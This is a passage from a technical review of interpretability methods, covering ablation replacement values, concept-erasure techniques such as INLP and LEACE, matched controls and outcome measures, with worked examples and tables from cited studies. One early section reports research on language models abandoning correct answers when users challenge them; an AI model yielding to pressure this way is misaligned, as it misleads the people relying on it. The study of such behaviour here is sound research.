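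That account may be too convenient, since it explains results that were already known. The favourable cases were also selected. Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the last layer for the units most closely tied to single cells, so their success does not show how often a clear pattern in a network matters. Morcos and colleagues did better in this respect by testing every unit, though their outcome measure was too broad.

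Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested the role of strength more directly. They asked language models factual questions and then challenged the correct answers, for example by asking "Are you certain about that?". In each model, they looked for a direction that separated cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from cases where it kept the correct one. They measured the direction's strength by AUROC (0.5 is chance) and decided before collecting any data that a usable direction must reach 0.70.

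They ablated the direction in three models:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in rate of switching, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, and even there about three-quarters of the switching remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but the table is too small to support that as a general rule. The intervals for the two Qwen models mostly overlap, so the data do not show that the weaker direction matters less. The three models also differ in other ways besides the strength of the direction.

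A convincing test would need many properties in many networks, chosen without knowing which ones the networks use. For each property, researchers would record how strong the structure is, then remove it and measure an outcome they had fixed in advance. As a control, they would remove the same number of random directions. Including networks with weights set by hand to carry out a known algorithm would help, because researchers would know without an ablation which properties those networks use. The shares of used and unused properties that have strong structure would then give the two probabilities in the formula for the odds of use. These probabilities may well differ by type of structure. For example, an active unit in the last layer could be good evidence of use by itself, while a high probe score in a middle layer could be very weak evidence.

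## What should replace the removed component?

Anyone who removes a component from a network has to put something in place of its output. The next layer multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, so every input needs a value, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The choice of replacement can change the measured effect a thousandfold.

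Write a(x) for the component's activation on input x. The common replacements are:

| Replacement | Value used instead of a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[a(X′)], the average over a dataset |
| Resampling | a(X′), where X′ is another input picked at random |
| Optimal constant | The c that gives the lowest average loss when the component always outputs c |
| Noise | a(x) + z, where z is random and averages zero |
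| Matched swap | a(x̃), where x̃ is x with one relevant detail changed |

The first four replacements carry no information about x, so they are ablations in the strict sense. Li and Janson call added noise and matched swaps "partial" ablations because a(x) + z still depends on x and x̃ shares most of its words with x. A matched swap is a form of activation patching.

### One component, six answers

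Suppose x is −1 or +1, equally often, and the correct output is x. A component outputs a = 5 + 0.1x, which is 4.9 or 5.1, and the next layer computes 10(a − 5), which equals x. The intact network makes no errors. If the component always outputs a constant c, the average squared error is

g(c) = 1 + 100(c − 5)²

The 1 is the error from not knowing x, and the second term is the error added by a bad constant. Zeroing the component gives g(0) = 2501. The mean, 5, is also the optimal constant, and it gives an error of 1. Resampling uses 4.9 half the time and 5.1 the other half, so the output is right half the time and otherwise off by 2, which makes the average squared error 2. A matched swap always supplies the value for the opposite x, so its error is 4. With noise, the error is 100 times the variance of the noise z. That is 1 if the noise has the same standard deviation as the component, 0.1,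 and 9 if its standard deviation is three times as large.

Almost all of the 2501 error comes from giving the next layer a value it never normally receives. Zero is 50 standard deviations below the component's average, and it makes the network output −50 when the right answer is always −1 or +1. Losing the component's information about the input adds 1 to the error, but someone who saw only the 2501 might think that information was vital.

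### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to measure how well the network could have done on a task without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement itself conveys, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training.

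Removing a component's information can raise the loss less than replacing it with wrong information. For example, a classifier might rely on one component to distinguish two inputs. If the classifier merely loses that information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

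The optimal constant always gives the smallest effect of any total ablation. If the replacement is random and independent of the input, the expected loss is an average of g(c) over c, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. In the example, resampling gives the average of g(4.9) and g(5.1), which is 2, while the minimum is 1.

Li and Janson tested how much the choice of replacement matters by removing each of the 156 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 small on a task that involves completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They found the optimal constants by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. For the median component, the effect with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the effect with zero, 17.7% of the effect with resampling and 33.0% of the effect with the mean.

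Their proof guarantees that these percentages are at most 100, so only how far they fall below 100 is informative. A better test of the method is whether it ranks components sensibly. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched swaps that changed the names, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation only if matched swaps rank components well.

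Li and Janson also tested circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand, replacing everything outside the circuit. When the replacements were means, resampled values or swaps, an automatic search found smaller circuits with a loss gap on the names task 84–85% lower than the handmade circuit's. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. If the handmade circuit contains the important parts, the three older methods made it look much worse than it is.

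If a component always conveys something definite, any constant, even the optimal one, will mislead the later layers to some extent. Li and Janson also concede that fitting constants could make the network use a mechanism that it didn't previously use for the task. They fit their constants to match the intact network's predictions, whereas the benchmark *MIB* (2025) minimises the loss on the task, so its constants may correct errors that the intact network makes.

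### Massive activations

Something very similar to the worked example happens in large language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence contains roughly 40,000 activations, of which at most four are this large. The largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation is about 0.2 in size. These massive activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

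The researchers replaced these values in the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, on text from Wikipedia. The intact model's perplexity was 5.47. Setting the massive activations to zero made it infinite, but setting them to their means left it at 5.47. For LLaMA2-13B, the three figures were 4.88, 5,729 and 4.88, so ΔL was about 7.1 with zero and about 0 with the mean. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

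Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the network needs whatever the input. The network depends heavily on their large size, but how they vary from one text to another hardly matters. A researcher needs to report both ablations to show this.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on the same kind of text:

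| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the huge activations with their means was harmless in all five models, but setting them to zero was catastrophic in some and nearly harmless in others. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which models would fail. So a network does not necessarily depend on a huge activation, and the harm from zeroing has to be measured for each model.

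The mean also has to come from the right positions. Owen and colleagues averaged massive activations at the first token separately from those elsewhere, because the two differ greatly in size. By contrast, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) fixed three whole dimensions, at every layer, to either zero or the layer's median. The loss rose from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1 in three models, whereas fixing random dimensions added at most 0.18. If the median covers all tokens, it is close to the value at an ordinary token, so it would remove the massive activations much as zero does. Li and Janson avoided this problem by averaging each position separately. In their zero ablations, they left the first position unchanged because it is the same for every input.

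### When zero is the milder choice

Replacing a unit with its mean sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly more when they removed more and more units from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so they used zero in all their experiments.

A likely reason is that these units output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose a unit is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while the next layer usually receives 0. The mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, as in the worked example, but Li and Janson note that it can be arbitrarily bad otherwise. For example, if a component is −1 or +1 and the next layer squares it, the output is always 1. Setting the component to its mean of 0 changes the output to 0, which wrongly suggests that the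 network uses the sign. Setting it to +1 leaves the output unchanged.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacements on one scale. They take a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let m be the midpoint of the component's two activations, and Δ its activation on the partner input minus its activation on the current one. A replacement value v then has the dose

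λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between its values on the two inputs, and −1 swaps those values. In the worked example, replacing the component with its mean is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −50 when x is +1 and +50 when x is −1, far outside the range that occurs naturally. Ahmad and colleagues tested a series of doses in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Between −1 and 1, the contributions of most later components they examined changed roughly in proportion to the dose, but beyond −1 the response levelled off. Ablations at unknown doses are therefore hard to compare, even in the same model.

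### Choosing what to remove

A unit is the simplest component to replace because it is a single number. An attention head is easier to get wrong. A transformer's attention block computes each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs by multiplying them all by one matrix before they enter the residual stream. Suppose two heads output h₁ and h₂, and the matrix turns these into (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂). Zeroing h₁ before the mixing gives (h₂, −h₂), which depends only on the second head. Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, h₁ − h₂), which still depends on both heads.

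*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong and right versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The wrong version runs without an error message, so a researcher has to check which numbers the code changes.

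A researcher can also remove a connection, which means replacing a component's output only in the input to one later component. Suppose a head feeds both a second head and the final output. Replacing the head's output everywhere affects both routes, so cutting one connection at a time is a better way to see which route matters. The choice can also affect how good a circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that scores for the names circuit changed when the researchers removed connections instead of whole components. One version had a median score well over 100% of the full model's performance.

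To remove a direction, take a vector u of length 1 and replace the activation h by

h − (u·h)u

Here u·h measures how far h extends along u. If h is (5, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then u·h is 3 and the result is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of this result with u is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so no component along u remains. The formula works only if u has length 1, so a probe's weight vector must first be divided by its length.

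Removing a direction this way is a zero ablation, with all its risks. If activations usually extend a long way along u, the result is far from anything later layers normally receive. The mean version replaces h by

h − (u·(h − μ))u

where μ is the average activation. If μ is (10, 0) in the example, the average extent along u is 6, and h becomes (6.8, 2.4), which extends 6 along u. This removes what the direction says about the current input but keeps its usual value. Li and Janson use this form when they test how well predictions read from the middle of a network match its behaviour. They also describe an optimal version, which adds the best constant along u.

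Patching a direction from another input can also activate a normally inactive route, which is the risk Lin and Liu raised. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues that shows this.

### Choosing what to measure

The result also depends on the outcome measure, as network C showed. Accuracy is how often the network ranks the correct answer first. The logit difference is the correct answer's score minus the score of a chosen wrong answer, which equals ln(p_correct ÷ p_wrong). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. It is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the intact network's probabilities and q is the ablated network's, and it is zero only if no probability changes.

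Suppose a model should answer "John", and the tempting wrong answer is "Mary". Here are two imaginary ablations:

| | Intact | First ablation | Second ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "John" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0625 |
| All other words | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.4375 |
| "John" comes first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rise in loss | – | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Fall in logit difference | – | 1.86 | 0 |
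| KL divergence | – | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Accuracy shows no effect in either case, and the loss cannot tell them apart. The logit difference shows that the first component helped to choose between the names, while the second only made names in general more likely. (The KL figures treat all other words as one.)

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference for this reason. They worked in the opposite direction from ablation, corrupting a prompt and then restoring one component's original activation. They object to probability mainly because it can miss components that make the model worse. After they swapped a name in the prompt, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful component could lower it by at most 0.03. One head known to hurt performance lowered it by 0.022, too little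 to meet their detection threshold, but they could detect the head using the logit difference. Ordinary ablation has the same problem when the probability is already high. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.99, removing a harmful component can raise it by at most 0.01.

Accuracy is limited in the same way. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right and 0% of a set of sums. No ablation could lower its accuracy on the sums, and its accuracy on copying could stay high even if an ablation made it much less confident. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third but does not necessarily change the model's first choice.

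The logit difference requires an obvious wrong answer, which ordinary text rarely provides. For such text, the usual measures are the loss on the correct words and the KL divergence from the original predictions. Li and Janson point out that KL needs fewer examples, since it uses the full distribution of predictions for each input instead of only the word that came next. But if a component only adds noise that neither helps nor hurts on average, removing it produces a positive KL even though the average loss stays the same.

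### Which replacement for which claim

The right replacement depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| The network fails if this component outputs nothing | Zero |
| The network uses what the component conveys about the input | Mean or optimal constant |
| The network uses one particular fact, such as which name came first | Matched swap |

Researchers disagree mainly about the first row. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends using zero to study attention heads in reasoning models. It splits a head's output into an average and a variation around it. Zero removes both, while the mean removes only the variation, so zero better tests what happens without the head's entire contribution. On this view, the 2500 in the worked example is a real effect, because the next layer depends on the component to supply the 5. Li and Janson would class it as spoofing,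 since a constant could also supply the 5. Both sides agree about what the network does, but disagree about whether a constant contribution counts towards a component's importance.

Another, weaker reason *Thinking Sparks!* gives for using zero is that the mean ablations it tried often failed to separate one group of heads from another. Zero might separate them only because some heads have larger average outputs. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the head is necessary under complete removal, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) interprets its zero ablations just as cautiously. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also used zero, but acknowledged that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and reran its main experiments with means.

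Researchers also disagree about whether the replacement should keep the network in a state it could reach by itself. Zhang and Nanda prefer matched swaps because the substituted prompt is an ordinary sentence, while noise produces inputs unlike anything in training. In the names task, certain heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise on the repeated name, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. For recall of facts in GPT-2 XL, noise made the effects of some middle layers two to five times larger than swaps did. But noise doesn't always exaggerate effects. When Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant on the same model, the largest effect among groups of attention layers rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the effect of a stretch of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

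Li and Janson doubt that staying within the normal range is a workable standard for internal components. The other units in a layer nearly determine any one unit's value, so almost any change creates a combination that the network would never produce itself. Even an activation from one ordinary sentence doesn't fit with the activations from another. They argue that what matters is whether the combination gives later layers false information. In principle, designers could make zero a "no information" signal by training the network with random components switched off (dropout). But that produces a different network, probably with more duplicated computation, and doesn't help with one that already exists.

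Until researchers agree on a replacement, it is safer to repeat each experiment with several, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did with zeros, means and matched swaps. The choice also affects comparisons between tools. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that strong gradient-based methods for ranking components did much worse when tested by zeroing components instead of swapping them.

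Claims of sufficiency need the most care, because testing them means replacing nearly the whole network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the measured necessity of a circuit varied by only seven percentage points between zero, mean and resampling ablation. But when everything outside the circuit was replaced, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. Zeros may have scored highest because zeroed components add nothing to the residual stream that could compete with the circuit's output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* likewise found lower scores with resampling than with means, and higher scores when the mean came from more examples. Whether a circuit counts as sufficient can therefore depend more on the replacement values than on the circuit itself.

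## When does a rise in loss count as evidence?

Training fits the later layers of a network to the activations that the earlier layers normally produce, so almost any change to those activations makes the network worse. A rise in loss after an ablation is therefore weak evidence by itself. What matters is how much more damage the ablation does than a control ablation of matched size:

excess effect = ΔL with the structure removed − average ΔL with a control removed

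Suppose removing a direction adds 0.30 to the loss, and removing a random direction adds 0.28 on average. The excess is only 0.02, so most of the damage depends little on which direction is removed. The excess should also appear where the hypothesis predicts it. If a direction carries part of speech, removing it should make the network worse at choosing between a noun and a verb, but much less so at choosing between two nouns.

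### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, includes controls of this kind. It removes a property by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear probe first learns to predict the property, using one weight vector per label. The researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along those vectors, which makes that probe useless. Other directions may still encode the property, so they train a new probe on what is left and repeat until a probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. For the 12 coarse parts of speech, each round removed 12 directions, so 22 rounds removed 264. BERT's word-prediction layer then predicts words from the altered activations.

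The first control removes as many directions as the ablation did, but picks them at random. A second control tests whether the damage came from losing information that merely accompanies the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. It adds 32 numbers to each altered activation to identify the word's true label, then retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to account for the damage.

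They tested six properties. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With true labels restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (e.g. subject, object) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
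| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroyed most of its accuracy. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by only about 5 points more than removing the same number of random directions, though without that control they would look like the most important property by far. The corresponding difference was 28 points for coarse part of speech and 44 for fine-grained. Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt accuracy here, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, slightly more than removing random directions did.

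The control also affects Elazar and colleagues' finding of almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much that property matters for word prediction. They measured importance by accuracy after removal, which depends heavily on how many directions they had to remove. Ranking the six properties by excess damage instead gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.58 with probe accuracy, though six properties are too few to support either figure.

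If accuracy recovers fully once the labels are restored, that does not prove that the removal took away only the label. Attaching labels and retraining the output layer adds 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed, which is why accuracy with the labels often ended up above that of the intact model. Retraining can also teach the output layer to use whatever information survived. A failure to recover is more informative. For dependency labels, accuracy stayed 20 points below the intact model's, so INLP must have removed a good deal of other information as well.

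### Mean projection and LEACE

Barez and colleagues note that erasure can leave some of the target information behind or damage other concepts. Two newer methods are designed to remove less. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label and subtracts the average for all the other labels. It then removes the resulting directions in a single step, with at most twelve directions for twelve labels.

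LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is based on a theorem. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average activation. An eraser therefore only has to make those averages equal. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, derives the formula that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

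Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

A layer with two units shows how the methods differ. Unit 2 is 2 or −2 equally often for nouns and verbs, so it carries no information about part of speech. Unit 1 is half the value of unit 2, plus 1 for a noun or minus 1 for a verb.

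| Word | Original | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (2, 2) | (1.2, 2.4) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Noun | (0, −2) | (−0.8, −1.6) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Verb | (0, 2) | (0.8, 1.6) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Verb | (−2, −2) | (−1.2, −2.4) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |

INLP removes the direction (1, −0.5), which separates nouns from verbs by the widest gap. The averages for nouns and verbs still differ afterwards, and a suitable threshold on what remains classifies three of the four words correctly. Another round would remove everything that remains, including the harmless unit 2. Mean projection deletes unit 1 and keeps unit 2. LEACE replaces unit 1 with the value that unit 2 predicts for it, which preserves the part of unit 1 unrelated to the difference between nouns and verbs. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE, compared with 2 for mean projection.

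The difference was large when *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than guessing. The LEACE method removed only 17. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

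LEACE changes a model's activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer at once. Using it this way to erase part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Both methods removed the same linear information, so a researcher who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. Even LEACE may overestimate it. In Pythia-6.9B, LEACE raised the loss to 3.57, while a model that predicts from token frequencies alone would score 2.66. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than ignoring context, so some of that rise is probably due to general disruption.

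### Which of the original conclusions survive

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods on the three grammatical properties whose data they could obtain. Each cell gives two word-prediction accuracies, the first after removing the property and the second after removing the same number of random directions instead.

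| Method | Dependency label | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the target for dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the target did more damage in all three cases, including when the word was hidden.

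The INLP reversals are weak evidence about BERT because the random control removed far more information than INLP did, even though it removed the same number of directions. INLP needed more rounds than in the original study and removed 779 directions for dependency labels. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions left the output layer with no information. The directions INLP learned overlap much more. In the hidden-word version, removing 738 of them lowered the rank of the activations by only 425.

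The evidence still supports the claim that BERT's word prediction relies on part of speech, but the effect is smaller than first reported. Removing the coarse tags lowered performance by 32 points in the original study, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Support for the claim about fine-grained tags now comes from the newer methods, since the INLP result did not replicate. The evidence that BERT relies on dependency labels is now stronger than the original 5-point excess.

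The evidence on named entities and phrase boundaries still comes only from the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected little from retesting them because, they said, INLP had given no clear results for either. This is true of phrase boundaries, but removing named-entity information had reduced performance by 9 points more than removing random directions. Their results for the other properties come from a single run on one model, although they report that repeated runs gave similar numbers.

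### Matching the size of the control

Controls for mean projection have the opposite problem from the INLP controls. Activations vary more along some directions than others, so removing twelve informative directions can change an activation much more than removing twelve random ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured this change with the cosine similarity c between the activations before and after removal. For a perpendicular projection, the share of squared length removed is 1 − c². With the word hidden, c was 0.88 after removing the directions for coarse part of speech and 0.99 after removing random ones, so the first removal took away about 23% of the squared length and the second about 2%.

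The INLP experiment provides a stricter control. Removing 240 random directions gave a cosine of 0.83, a bigger change than mean projection made, but left accuracy higher, at 54.3% compared with 48.6% after mean projection removed part of speech. The size of the change therefore does not explain the result for coarse part of speech.

Researchers can design controls that match the size of the intervention they are testing. For sparse features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds other features to the control in random order until the removed vector is about as long as the target's. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three controls for steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one. The first is a random direction of the same length. The second is fitted by the usual procedure but with shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure produces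 effective directions regardless of what the labels mean. The third and strictest changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, measured by KL divergence. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three kinds of control had effects near zero.

A baseline should include more than one random direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the outcome of interest by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The probe's direction still had much larger effects, of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. If the probe's direction had had a weaker effect, the result could have depended on which random direction was chosen.

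A researcher can also check how well a removal worked before looking at behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) trains separate probes on separate data to measure completeness (how thoroughly the target property has gone) and selectivity (how well other properties have survived). For example, in "the boy with the keys locks the door", an intervention on the subject's number should preserve the information that "keys" is plural. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2CS ÷ (C + S), so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give 0.64. In BERT, methods that switched a property to its other value scored much better than methods that removed it, and no method was reliable at every layer. The paper tests INLP and another removal method, but not mean projection or LEACE.

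### Units that should not matter

For single units, the simplest control is a random set of the same size. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used half the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then ablated those units and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units over four draws. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

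A more demanding comparison removes the units that the same analysis ranks lowest. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units that support theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people believe and want. They compared activations on stories about false beliefs and stories about misleading photographs. Removing the top-ranked units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random or bottom-ranked ones. They also ranked units by comparing their responses to hard and easy arithmetic. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom-ranked units lowered accuracy the most. Removing the units found with arithmetic also lowered accuracy on theory of mind more than removing the units found with the stories.

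Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried again with far more stories and 20 language models. They asked whether the same units support theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. As a control, they used a "least active" set of equal size. They chose these units because their activity differed least between the two kinds of story, so the units could be highly active on both.

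In their statistical model, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35), only 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) more than ablating the control units. For pragmatics, the drop was 0.30 and the excess over the control units was 0.07. Ablating the control units, which should not have mattered, therefore caused roughly three-quarters as much damage. Three of their eight ways of choosing units accounted for most of the excess.

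The researchers also predicted that the units would matter more for pragmatics than for general language ability, but the data did not support this, as the estimated difference was 0.17 with an interval of −0.07 to 0.41. The fall in general language ability was not clearly above zero, but its interval reached 0.35, so it could have been as large as the fall in pragmatics. In further tests, ablation hurt the models' object tracking about as much as their performance on the social tasks. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the two social skills share units, but it does not show that those units are specifically social.

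### Separating components that overlap

Controls can also mislead when a component belongs to two categories. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Many researchers credited it to induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Others credited function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To compute a head's function-vector score, researchers average its output over normal prompts, then insert that average when the model is given prompts whose examples have scrambled answers. The head scores high if this helps the model answer correctly.

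*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, but the top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore hurt performance by also removing some function-vector heads.

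When heads were chosen by score alone, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. A second test ablated induction heads but spared any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and ablated function-vector heads but spared any that were also among the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still did serious harm. The function-vector heads were identified on 26 tasks and the damage was measured on 19 others, so the result does not depend on testing the heads on the tasks used to find them.

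The choice of outcome measure mattered even more. The studies had disagreed partly because they used "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities. Earlier work had measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

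Heads also differ by depth, so a random control should match the layers as well as the number of heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this by matching the number of random heads removed from each layer to the number of induction heads removed from that layer.

### Measuring the network's loss, not the probe's

These controls don't help if the researcher measures the wrong error. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, studied a vision transformer trained to classify images. A linear probe could estimate from its activations how far away each part of a scene was. Removing the probe's direction from the activations raised the probe's error in estimating depth by 49–165%, while removing random directions usually changed it by less than 1%. Sanghavi calls the direction "load-bearing", but these results don't measure the transformer's error in classifying images.

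Algebra explains both results. The probe's estimate is w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the probe's weights and b is a constant. Removing the direction of w makes w·h zero for every image, so the probe always outputs b, and its error must rise if its estimates were useful before. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so removing it barely changes the estimate. Both results would occur even if the classifier ignored depth.

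Network B from the earlier example has two units, and its output depends only on unit 2. Zeroing unit 1 makes a previously perfect probe of that unit useless, but B's own error stays at zero.

Removing a fraction α of the direction changes w·h to (1 − α)w·h, which shrinks smoothly whatever the network does. A smooth rise in error as the removal gets stronger therefore does not count against circularity, contrary to Sanghavi's argument. The size of the rise is also hard to interpret. If w·h averages 0.2 and b is 0.1, the estimates average 0.3 before removal and all equal 0.1 after it. This shift adds error that has nothing to do with how well the layer distinguishes near from far.

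The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the ablation shows only what the probe depends on, and that a causal claim about the model would require measuring the model's classifications. That experiment would be easy to run. It would compare the rise in classification loss from removing the depth direction with the rise from removing random directions that change the activations by the same amount.

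### What a reported effect needs

Fitting and testing on the same examples can make a removal look more precise than it is. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) splits its 200 examples into 120 for fitting the eraser, 40 for training a fresh probe and 40 for the final test. Another test keeps whole groups of instructions apart, so success cannot depend on familiar wording.

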